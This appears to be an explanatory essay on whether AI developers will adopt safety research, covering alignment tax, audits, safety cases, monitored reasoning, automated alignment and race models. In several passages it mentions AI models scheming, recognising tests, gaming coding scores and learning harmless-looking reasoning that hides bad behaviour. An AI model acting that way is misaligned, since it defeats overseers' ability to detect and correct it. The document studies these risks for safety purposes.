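# Adoption assumptions in AI safety research agendas

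## What does it mean for a safety agenda to assume its own adoption?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims that nobody intended. The field is divided into research agendas, which are lines of work that each have a stated goal and a plan for reaching it. An agenda has a theory of change, the chain of events by which the research would reduce risk. Many of these chains require a developer (a company that trains advanced AI models and decides how to test and release them) to use the research, often at some disadvantage to itself. An adoption assumption is the premise that the developer will use it.

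In a hypothetical case, a researcher develops an accurate test for hidden misalignment, in which a model behaves well while people are checking and pursues other aims when they are not. The test takes three weeks per model. The paper covers only the method and its error rates.

### From the paper to a delayed release

Several things still have to happen before the test makes any model safer. Somebody at the developer has to learn of it, preferably somebody with a say in the release schedule. Engineers then have to integrate it, which means adapting research code to a model the researcher has never seen and finding three weeks for the work in a full schedule. They have to run it on the version that customers will get, with enough effort to have a fair chance of finding a problem. If they find one, the company has to delay, change or withhold the model. It also has to keep doing all this under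 pressure for each later model, including when a rival releases a better one.

Adoption here means all five steps. People often use the word to mean only that a company has integrated a tool, which is less than halfway through those steps.

Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of going well, given that every earlier step has. The chance that all the steps so far have gone well then falls from 80% to 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A researcher can therefore be fairly optimistic about every step even though the whole sequence would fail about two times in three. The multiplication is valid only because each 80% is conditional on the earlier steps going well. If it were each step's chance taken by itself, the chance of all five going well could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on whether the failures fall in the same companies or in different ones.

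*Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan, Burls and Glasziou, 2011) examined a similar chain in medicine, in which a physician must become aware of a guideline, agree with it, adopt it and then adhere to it. It reviewed 11 studies covering 29 recommendations and found median adherence of 34%, equivalent to about 76% of physicians continuing at each of the four steps. Some were lost at every step, but the largest loss depended on the kind of advice. For drug recommendations it came between adoption and adherence, and for recommendations on medical management it came between awareness and agreement. More publicity would therefore have done little for the drug guidelines, because most physicians already knew about them.

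The comparison with physicians is imperfect. There are thousands of physicians and only a handful of leading AI developers, so informing the right people should be easier in AI. However, a physician doesn't usually lose patients to a competitor for following a guideline.

That last difference mostly affects one step, acting on the result. This step differs in kind from the other four because delaying a product costs much more than running a check. The developer knows in advance what the test will cost, and may be able to run part of it alongside other work before release. After a bad result, nobody can say how long a repair will take or whether one exists, and competitors keep selling in the meantime. The developer also faces this decision only when a model fails. It could run the test for years on models that pass, and nobody outside the company, perhaps nobody inside it either, would know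 how it would respond to a failure.

If the chance of acting on a bad result is 20% instead of 80%, the total drops from 33% to about 8%, and perfecting the other four steps would raise it only to 20%. A researcher who cuts the test from three weeks to three days has done something useful, but hasn't raised that 20% limit.

### Lowering the tax and getting it paid

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra money, time or computing power a developer spends, or the capability it gives up, to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) developed much of the idea's current form in *Current work in AI alignment*, a conference talk from August 2019. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists the talk as the first recorded use of the term and quotes Christiano's description of the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano credited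 the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

In that talk, the alignment tax is a loss of competence, the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and the most capable AI the user could have had. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines it more broadly, as any additional cost of making an AI aligned. A test calls for the broader definition. The three-week test delays the release but doesn't reduce the model's abilities, so the narrow definition would leave it out.

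LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, an aligned system loses all its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI. Real cases presumably fall in between, and even a fairly small tax may cause trouble. An essay titled *Reshaping the AI Industry* supposes that someone finds a trick that robustly solves alignment but adds 10% to the computing power needed to train a model, or is just a bit awkward to implement. The essay suggests that the leading companies might promise to use it as soon as they train a model they consider dangerous, and then misjudge when that is, or that researchers might skimp on it. If every sufficiently large model needs the method, a single careless training run is a failure. These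 are guesses about behaviour, with no data behind them, but they concern the later steps of adoption, which can fail even when the tax is small.

Christiano divides work on the tax into reducing it and getting it paid. People can reduce it by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align, or by making existing algorithms easier to align. They can get it paid by persuading individual developers, or by helping groups of developers coordinate so that they can all afford to pay. The talk then turns to ways of reducing the tax. Christiano also posted the talk's overview slide in *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019). In a comment on that post, the researcher Rohin Shah observed that strategy and policy work appears on the slide partly as a way of improving our ability to pay.

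This is a sensible division of labour, because someone who is good at designing training methods may be useless at negotiating an industry agreement. But it also lets researchers stop early. Reducing the tax is a technical problem with publishable results, while getting companies to accept it is classed as "governance" and left to others. Christiano's scheme doesn't establish that anyone is doing that work, or that they know how large the tax is. The people trying to get the tax accepted need technical researchers to tell them its size, when it would arise and which companies would bear it, and a paper that ends with the error rates leaves this information out.

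For a test, reducing the tax also can't be cleanly separated from persuading developers to accept it. The tax is small when the model passes but may be enormous when it fails. Research can reduce the tax of passing, but it can reduce the tax of failing only if the test also shows what to repair. Otherwise, whoever is responsible for adoption must persuade developers to accept the full tax of failing.

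Coverage, the share of relevant developers, models and uses to which a safety measure is applied, also matters. The 33% above could mean that a given developer has a one-in-three chance of completing all five steps, or that a third of developers complete them and the rest do not. In the second case, untested models certainly exist.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* (the last phrase is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) turns this into an argument against the research itself. Without regulation, developers can choose whether to use safety research, so cautious ones use it and slow down while reckless ones skip it and keep their speed. Since more capable developers also improve faster, an early lead grows, and the company that finishes in front is more likely to be a reckless one than if the research had never existed. The argument applies only if using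 the research slows a company down, so it doesn't apply to techniques that add no burden or that improve the product. Where the research does slow companies down, there is reason to think that half the coverage may bring less than half the benefit, and conceivably a loss.

### Argued for, stated or silent

Working on something that developers have to adopt is still reasonable. A great deal of valuable work requires something of developers, though agendas differ in how much. How the researcher handles the adoption assumption matters, and there are three ways to handle it.

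A researcher can argue for the assumption that developers will adopt a method. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models (6.9 billion parameters) on text, about 1% of which was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. On questions that offered the model an aligned and a misaligned course of action, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. They also argue that developers could accept the method. It needs no change to the model's architecture or training algorithm, and no data filtering. Most of the benefit comes from adding the documents in the last tenth of the base model's training, so a company would not have to retrain from scratch. Average performance across seven common capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points.

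Tice and colleagues call that tax minimal, but four points may not look minimal to a company whose newest model leads its rival's by two, and results from a model of this size don't show what the loss would be in one many times larger. Making the argument is still useful because it gives readers a specific claim to dispute. The method also happens to avoid the hardest step, since changing the training data doesn't produce a bad result that someone must then act on.

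Or the researcher can state adoption as a condition, for example by writing that the three-week test reduces risk only if developers run it before release and hold back the models that fail. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) does this at greater length for its own proposal, a set of norms under which companies would open their safety claims to hostile checking by others. A company that adopts the norms alone takes on the work of disclosure, documentation and review and gets nothing back while its competitors abstain. The paper calls this a first-mover disadvantage and warns that any plan ignoring it will overestimate adoption. It also suggests a partial remedy, which is for funders to set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. Those grants would pay the outsiders who do the checking but would not compensate a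 company for letting them in, so the proposal still depends largely on companies choosing to adopt the norms.

Or the researcher can say nothing about adoption, as in the invented paper. This is the only fault at issue here. When a paper states the condition, a funder or another researcher can estimate the odds of adoption and reduce the expected benefit to match (sometimes called an adoption-adjusted value). A researcher who leaves it out is in effect setting the odds at 100%, and nobody will think to check that assumption.

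A paper that claims only to detect hidden misalignment with a certain error rate does not need to show that companies will use its method, just as a chemist who reports a better catalyst does not need to show that factories will buy it. But when a grant application or an agenda presents the same result as a reduction in the risk from AI, it makes a claim about what companies will do, and the error rate is not evidence for that claim.

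There is some evidence that the missing steps matter in practice. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from a May 2026 meeting, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at the leading developers and at government safety institutes. They concluded that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Elsewhere the document says only that "some" incidents were "likely" preventable, by means such as fine-tuning, monitoring and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults). Neither claim is backed by a count of incidents. Still, the document sets priorities for technical research and excludes AI policy, so its contributors had little reason to play down what new techniques can do.

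The finding fits some problems much better than others. The contributors judged the science on AI-generated images of child abuse comparatively mature, and named standardisation and adoption among the main obstacles. The science on hidden misalignment is far less mature. Some models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour, so the accurate test in the invented case does not yet exist, and research on it is worth doing. The contributors thought a company that got a bad result might escalate it quickly and work to reduce the risk, or might play it down and get on with other priorities. They noted that audits of how AI companies handle such results are not common.

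## Which alignment proposals depend on what developers choose to do?

Almost all alignment proposals depend on what developers choose to do, but they require very different things. A company that audits its models may have to discard weeks of training, while one that changes its training data may only lose a few points on a benchmark. Much of the field falls into seven families of proposals. The proposals vary considerably in how openly they discuss what they require of developers.

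### Capability tests tied to promises

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to put certain safeguards in place before going further if a model has a certain dangerous ability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can talk a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will hold the model back until it can reliably stop members of the public from getting that help. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, traces the idea to early 2023, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, formulated it with advice from Christiano and others. Developers then built their safety frameworks around the idea. These are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) reports that by September 2024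 three leading developers had published fairly detailed frameworks and sixteen companies had announced that they would produce something similar.

The testing itself seems cheap. In an argument about American safety regulation on the blog Strange Loop Canon, one writer put the direct cost at about a thousandth of the cost of training a model. People at AI companies had suggested 1% instead, because most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay. The opposing writer thought such low estimates hold only if safety work can be strictly separated from everything else a company does, and that it never can be. These estimates are rough and second-hand, and they cover only the cost of a test that the model passes.

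A company has to make the larger sacrifice only if the danger appears. Karnofsky presents this as the attraction of the framework, since companies can prepare for risks without slowing down unnecessarily. This makes the commitment easy to sign, but the sacrifice comes at an awkward time, because a model that can guide someone through difficult laboratory work is probably also the most valuable model the company has ever made. If the necessary safeguard doesn't exist yet, the company has to wait until somebody invents it.

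Karnofsky acknowledges that the framework relies on goodwill. Most discussion up to mid-2024 concerned voluntary commitments, but Karnofsky wrote for a wider group of actors, some of whom could enforce the framework. Without enforcement, a company can change the commitments it has made.

### Audits that send a model back

An alignment audit looks for bad aims, unlike a capability test, which looks for dangerous abilities. *Putting up Bumpers*, by Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman, sets out a plan built around such audits. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

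The developer starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and fine-tunes it (trains it further) to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points during fine-tuning, staff audit the model with many methods at once, including interpretability tools, which examine its internal workings as well as its answers. If an audit produces a warning sign, staff look for the cause, perhaps in the training logs or in a badly designed reward. They then rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. When the warning signs stop, the developer releases the model and keeps monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears after release, staff search for the cause again. Bowman hypothesizes, without treating it as certain, that this loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds and that the resulting model will very likely be aligned.

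To Bowman's credit, the plan includes acting on a bad result as a numbered step. In a small example of this working, tests showed that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were gaming their scores on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly fixed the problem by adjusting the fine-tuning.

A round can involve as little as removing a batch of badly labelled data, or it can mean discarding large parts of an expensive training run. The amount of auditing has no obvious upper limit either. A commenter on *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* quotes Anthropic researchers who thought that finding all the features of the older Claude 3 Sonnet, the internal patterns that stand for concepts, would take much more computing power than training the model had.

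Bowman expects about half a dozen individually unreliable methods to be enough, because a misaligned model would have to evade all of them. If each method independently misses such a model 30% of the time, all six miss it about 0.07% of the time. But the same managers receive all six warnings. If they have a 20% chance of releasing the model anyway, a misaligned model is released about 20% of the time, and adding a seventh method makes almost no difference.

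Bowman more or less concedes that if aligning a model proves slow and expensive, the plan succeeds only if competition and regulation leave developers as much time as they need. Competition also matters earlier, when staff decide whether to respond to an ambiguous warning. Bowman wants those judgements to be "responsive to the broader competitive and regulatory landscape", arguing that deeper investigation is prudent when other companies aren't already taking much greater risks. There is a reasonable case for that, but it means a company would investigate least when competition is strongest. Haste does further damage, since each round of fixing and retesting selects slightly for models whose problems the audits miss. With some bad luck, a developer that has only two or three methods could end up with a dangerous model after a handful of rounds.

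Anthropic describes itself as "committed to investing seriously" in such measures. That is a promise to build the audits, but it doesn't settle how long the company would delay a model that failed them. Bowman's earlier plan, *The Checklist*, warned that nothing in it was "a firm commitment on behalf of Anthropic".

### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas an if-then commitment lets the developer proceed with a model unless a test finds a problem. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It describes four kinds of argument: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers say it is safe.

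Engineers in Britain's nuclear industry have written safety cases since 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from that tradition, criticize how AI researchers have adapted it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A conventional safety case runs from the start of development to decommissioning, whereas the AI versions mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. An AI safety case tends to conclude that a model is safe because the developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. The danger is "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a document that merely approves a decision already made.

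A safety case of the older kind would require much more work from a developer than writing up test results before a release, which takes some staff time. It would affect how the company chooses architectures and training methods, and someone would have to maintain it for as long as the model was in use.

If nobody can complete the safety case for a model, the company must hold the model back until somebody can. That might take years when the case has to rule out hidden misalignment. Older industries wrote their safety cases under regulation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their own frameworks, but a company that writes a case under its own voluntary policy also decides whether the case is good enough.

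Clymer and colleagues address both companies and regulators, so their proposal doesn't rely entirely on goodwill. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that it was still largely unclear how anyone could use safety cases. In remarks collected in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from misaligned AI, accepts that safety cases would influence companies' behaviour but expects the effects to be "relatively small, especially for relatively less responsible companies". Even a company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can argue that stopping would leave the field to worse people, and nearly every company can convince itself of this.

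### Readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second AI can read it for signs of a bad plan. Reading it takes fairly little effort, but it is harder for developers to forgo changes that could make the reasoning misleading or unreadable. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write such reasoning and behave as before. If the developer moves to a design that reasons in internal numbers instead of words, there is nothing to read. Either change might make the product better or cheaper, so keeping the reasoning readable could mean turning down improvements in one model after another.

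When a monitor finds an incriminating passage in a model's written reasoning, the company has to find and fix whatever caused the behaviour without training against the written reasoning. Penalising the model for the passage is the obvious fix, but it can make the monitor less reliable.

Bowman's plan relies on readable reasoning only "to the limited extent" that models produce it. It also assumes that, if recent design trends continue, models will do little more hidden reasoning than they do now. Developers decide whether those trends continue, so this technical forecast is also an adoption assumption. Feakins and colleagues treat this as a management decision, suggesting that before building a new architecture, managers might consider the risk of reasoning that performs better but is harder to follow. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may also need to filter detailed discussions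 of monitoring out of the training data, since these could help a model work out when someone is reading its reasoning.

### Using AI to do the alignment research

The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute outlines a typical plan of this kind in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). A developer builds AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirms that they are not scheming (secretly working against the developer). The developer then uses them to assemble safety cases for each new generation of agents, automating more of the research each time. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, they take over main responsibility for the research.

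The appeal of automating alignment research is speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. An AI that matches the best human alignment researchers should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it could then help with the rest of the work. Carlsmith thinks this approach has a real chance of success if people can judge the AI's research, can prevent scheming or get good work out of the AI despite it, and provide enough time, data, computing power and staff. Carlsmith calls failure on the last condition extremely serious and admits, "I don't have fancy responses."

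The essay that drew the comment about interpretability, which also appeared on the EA Forum, argues that AI companies probably won't assign most of their human-level AIs to alignment. They already employ many human researchers and assign only a small percentage of them to alignment. If it will make sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, it ought to make sense to put most human researchers on it today. Since companies don't do that, they will most likely divide their AI labour in the same way, with nearly all of it going to capabilities. The company in second place will be at most a few months behind, so the leader will have the same reason to hurry that it has now. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* had raised much the same worry about an earlier plan.

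The essay considers the reply that today's systems are far from dangerous and that priorities will change when systems get close. This position is consistent, since a company might sensibly spend little on safety now and a lot later, which would make its present budget weak evidence of its future one. The essay answers that a company with such intentions should prove them by putting safety first today. That seems too strict a test of sincerity, but it is fair to ask for evidence, because a promise to change priorities later is easy to make and nobody can check it yet.

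The comparison with human staff has another weakness. People choose their own subjects and take years to train, so a company can't quickly move half its engineers into alignment. Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's plan, argued that automation changes this because shifting effort then means reassigning chips, and asking for more chips is easier than asking people to give up work they find exciting. Automation would remove this practical obstacle but not the competitive one, which the essay mainly relies on.

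In a reply to the essay, Greenblatt accepts its forecast for the sake of argument and asks whether it matters. Suppose a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment now and the same share once it has human-level AI. Its alignment workforce becomes more powerful as the problem becomes harder, so alignment might keep pace with capabilities without the company changing its priorities. Greenblatt doesn't claim this guarantees success, which depends on the relative difficulty of alignment and capabilities research.

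Suppose that 50 of 1,000 researchers work on alignment and the other 950 on capabilities, and that an AI multiplies the output of both groups by ten. Alignment research now goes ten times as fast, but any given dangerous capability also arrives in a tenth of the time, so the same amount of alignment research is finished by then as without the AI. Keeping alignment's share of research constant therefore prevents automation from leaving alignment behind, but it doesn't help if alignment research was already going to finish too late.

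For more alignment research to be complete when a given capability arrives, either alignment's share has to rise or alignment has to gain more from AI labour than capabilities research does. Greenblatt gives reasons to expect the second. Safety research seems to be held back more by a shortage of researchers than of computing power, and some of it is pure theory that needs almost no computing. There might also be a solution that settles the problem more or less for good, while capabilities research probably needs one new idea after another. Suppose a tenfold workforce raises alignment output eightfold but capabilities output only fourfold, because capabilities experiments have to wait for chips. Twice as much alignment research is then complete when a given capability arrives, even though alignment's share is still 5%.

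Those multipliers are invented, and nobody in the exchange offers measured ones. The commenter's quotation about Claude 3 Sonnet was a counterexample to this argument, because that kind of interpretability would need enormous computing power. If much alignment research has similar needs, the advantage shrinks or disappears. Greenblatt also expects the chance of success to keep rising as a company spends more on alignment. He thinks that pausing capabilities work at roughly human level, even for a few years, would help greatly, but he considers such a pause unlikely.

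The essay makes the better case about what companies will do, and Greenblatt hardly disputes it. Greenblatt shows that the plan may need less from companies than its critics suppose, but the 5% argument concerns only the budget. If tests show that the agents are scheming, or nobody can tell whether they are, the developer has to stop trusting their research and put off building their successors. A steady budget doesn't make that decision easier. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* also objects to the plan even where companies follow it, because they would be using an untried technique on a problem of unknown difficulty.

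One version of the plan states what it requires of the company. *AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes it as a world where America makes only good choices. The alignment roadmap published alongside the scenario assumes much less. One of the scenario's authors confirmed in an online discussion that the roadmap is written for "Plan C", a label from the scale of political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025).

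Plan C assumes that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals and that its leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. The company keeps building until its AIs are generally capable enough to take over the research and manage their own successors. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make the AIs trustworthy before handing over to them. The lead limits the length of the pause, since a company that is three months ahead can't stop for a year and still be first.

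The roadmap predicts that companies will probably go past the relevant thresholds and let control pass to AI by default, as people become too slow to follow events. Even if a company followed the plan, the roadmap considers a takeover by misaligned AI arguably more likely than not. It also notes that the leading company can't solve the problem just by giving its methods away, because competitors who are racing hard will refuse any method with a high alignment tax.

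### New kinds of system

Some researchers would prefer to build a different kind of AI from the start. Guaranteed Safe AI designs combine an AI system with a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system's behaviour against that statement. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has proposed Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. It would form theories about what it observes and answer questions, stating how uncertain it is. People could use it to speed up science, or as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems are about to do.

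These proposals require the most from developers, who would have to replace the method that makes their current products good. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. One condition is that people are unwilling or unable to bear the safety tax. Their example is a proposal to build only AI as weak as that of 2010, which would be safe, but nobody would follow it.

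Four of the seven techniques could still work if developers won't make large sacrifices for safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, easily qualifies because it also makes the product more useful and less likely to insult customers. It is uncertain whether debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, qualifies. Scientist AI does not, because Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification also fails, because it needs a person to break each task into parts.

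In Dung and Mai's comparison, three of the cheap techniques share almost all of their weaknesses, so a developer that used all three would gain little protection from combining them. Scientist AI has the fewest weaknesses apart from its cost. If these ratings are right, the techniques companies will accept tend to fail together, and companies won't adopt the one that would fail differently. The ratings are theoretical judgements that Dung and Mai call highly exploratory, and a single experiment could change several of them.

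They conclude that private companies are unlikely to pay for Scientist AI but that a well-funded public project might. They add briefly that systems with mathematical safety guarantees may perform too poorly for anyone to use.

Each design has a different kind of bad result. If a design requires a proof and there isn't one, the developer must not run the system. If a Scientist AI serves as a guardrail, the developer has to respect its vetoes, even when they stop profitable work. The guardrail would still be easier to adopt than a full replacement because the company could keep its existing models, but the company would again have to act on unwelcome results.

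### Changes to training data

Alignment pretraining, which adds documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training text, requires much less of developers. Tice and colleagues write that safety techniques are "more likely to be implemented when they incur a low safety tax", which includes both the difficulty of implementing a technique and any resulting loss of capability. They conclude that their method "does not obviously impose a safety tax that warrants foregoing adoption".

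Tice and colleagues' results mostly support this. Average benchmark scores fell by 4 points when the documents were added throughout training, but by only 2 when they were added late. The latest version added them after the ordinary training on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words), using only a billion extra tokens, half of them from the new documents. After the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, this version chose the misaligned option on 15.2% of questions, against 13.2% for the model that had the documents throughout, so it kept most of the benefit with half the benchmark loss. But on MMLU, a widely quoted test of general knowledge, both late versions fell from 53% to 47%, and a company might care more about those six points than about two on the average. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their training runs, so some of these differences may be due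 to chance.

Alignment pretraining is easy to adopt because it doesn't produce a bad result that developers must act on, but this also limits how far they can rely on it. Tice and colleagues warn against treating their findings as evidence that the method alone makes a system robustly safe. A careful developer would still audit the finished model and, if it failed, would face the same decision as any other developer whose model fails an audit.

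A low alignment tax may not be enough to get developers to adopt a proposal. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that most best practices are basic ideas people have known from the start, and that companies under competitive pressure still don't adopt them, so somebody has to enforce them.

Christiano's Alignment Research Center also made ease of adoption part of its goal. Its first projects were to look for algorithms that worked well in practice and that developers could adopt immediately. Christiano planned to describe the ideas publicly, talk to people at the companies, consult on implementation and advise outsiders who were pressing companies to take alignment seriously. He was "reasonably optimistic" about getting the ideas adopted, but he also sketched a fallback in case developers refused. A proposal that researchers all felt good about would give them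 something definite to campaign for.

### What each family assumes about the developer

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* separates two situations that are easy to confuse. In one, the developer shares the researcher's beliefs but has to hurry, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares much less about the risks, and people who do care have only some influence over it. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, describes a worse situation in *Ten people on the inside*, in which the company is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them, and perhaps ten employees are concerned about misalignment.

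A method that suits one developer can be useless at another. Bowman's plan and the AI 2040 roadmap both need a developer that is rushed but reasonable. A safety case that can stop a release needs a developer that would wait as long as necessary, or a regulator that could make it wait. Alignment pretraining might be adopted even at a developer where only ten people care about safety, because a small team could prepare the documents and the release schedule would hardly change.

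The assumptions in the last column of the table matter when someone cites a method as a reason to expect less risk, but not when a paper only describes the method.

| Family | Main cost to the developer | What a bad result requires | Assumption about the developer, and who states it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests with if-then commitments | Testing, very roughly 1% of training cost, plus any missing safeguards | Delay until the safeguards exist | It keeps a promise it could rewrite, unless someone enforces it; Karnofsky states this in part |
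| Alignment audits (bumpers) | Many audits and possibly repeated fine-tuning | Find the cause, rewind and retrain | It is willing, and competition leaves it enough time; Bowman states this |
| Safety cases | Evidence and staff time, ideally from design to retirement | Hold the model until the argument is complete | It stops when it can't show safety, or a regulator stops it; Clymer and colleagues address both |
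| Readable reasoning | Improvements in capability or price that it turns down | Fix the behaviour without training against the written reasoning | It keeps choosing readable designs; Bowman's plan treats this as a trend |
| AI doing alignment research | A share of AI labour and computing power, and perhaps a pause | Stop relying on untrustworthy agents and postpone their successors | It at least maintains the share and may have to spend its lead; Carlsmith and the AI 2040 roadmap state this |
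| New kinds of system | A less capable product and new training methods | Don't run an unproven system, or obey the guardrail's veto | It accepts a large tax, or a public project pays; Dung and Mai state this for Scientist AI |
| Changes to training data | About 2–4 points on average benchmarks in small models | Nothing directly, since the method gives no verdict | It accepts a small loss; Tice and colleagues argue for this |

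## When does it pay a developer to run a costly check?

A developer with limited goodwill may still run a check if it gains more than the check costs. In the simplest account, it runs the check if the cost is less than the reduction in the probability of an accident multiplied by its own loss from the accident.

In an invented example, a check costs $100 million in delay and cuts the risk of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the developer $5 billion and society as a whole $100 billion, so the check is worth $50 million to the developer and $1 billion to society. The developer skips it, although its value to society is ten times its cost.

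The developer would run the check if it cost less than $50 million. It would also run it if its own loss rose above $10 billion. Liability law tries to do roughly that, though a company can't lose more than it has. Customers might also pay for some of the check. The think tank CNAS (2026) expects business and government buyers to be more risk-averse than consumers, so a developer that sells mainly to banks might recover the $50 million shortfall.

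All this assumes that the developer acts on what it finds. Suppose 5% of models have a dangerous fault, and a faulty model causes an accident 20% of the time. Finding and repairing every fault then reduces the risk of an accident by one percentage point. But suppose the delay from a repair costs the developer $2 billion. If the check finds a fault, the developer expects to lose only 20% of $5 billion, or $1 billion, by releasing the model anyway, so it does, even though society's expected loss is $20 billion. A developer that foresees this has no reason to run even a free check, because the result won't change what it does.

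### What a rival adds

People who have a competitor may not weigh the costs and benefits of safety at all. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved the player one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players facing 60% and 90% did not differ significantly in how safely they played, although the higher risk should have made them more careful. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. There was weaker evidence that players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These findings are suggestive at most, because the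 researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and a short game is very different from a company board's decisions.

The best-known model of such a race is an older one, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. The losers' safety levels don't affect these probabilities.

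A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. Enmity runs from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution is short. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk in cases where the team would have won anyway, which with n equal teams is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

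s = μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is one half, so a disaster happens half the time. With five teams, it happens 80% of the time. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and 60% for five. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because it makes skill matter more relative to skimping on safety.

In the $100 million example, the developer skips the check because most of the loss falls on other people. Here, no outcome is worse for a team than a disaster, but the teams still cut their precautions because they also lose when a rival succeeds. Making developers pay for their accidents would therefore remove only part of the problem. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that, with enough competitors, firms race even when reaching the goal has negative expected value.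 Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing firms don't always rush and may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that more information can make disaster more likely. In the two-team case above, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, and it is also 67% if they learn each other's. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. But each team in this model chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously, and finds that secrecy makes a firm more tempted to break a shared slow pace, because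 it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Developers release one model after another and watch each other closely, so the second set of assumptions seems closer to the real industry.

### How cheaper safety turns into speed

Making safety cheaper, the natural response when checks are too expensive, does not always reduce risk. The governance researcher Robert Trager and four co-authors built a model that explains why. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems at little cost and every company learns the method, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

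In the model, a company chooses a point on a curve that gives the best performance it can reach at each level of safety. The discovery shifts the curve, so the company could keep its performance and be safer. It could also increase performance until it is back at its old level of risk, and a company with rivals has a reason to do that. This is called risk compensation. Cyclists who wear helmets may ride a little less carefully but usually keep most of the protection, while companies in a race can lose the entire safety gain.

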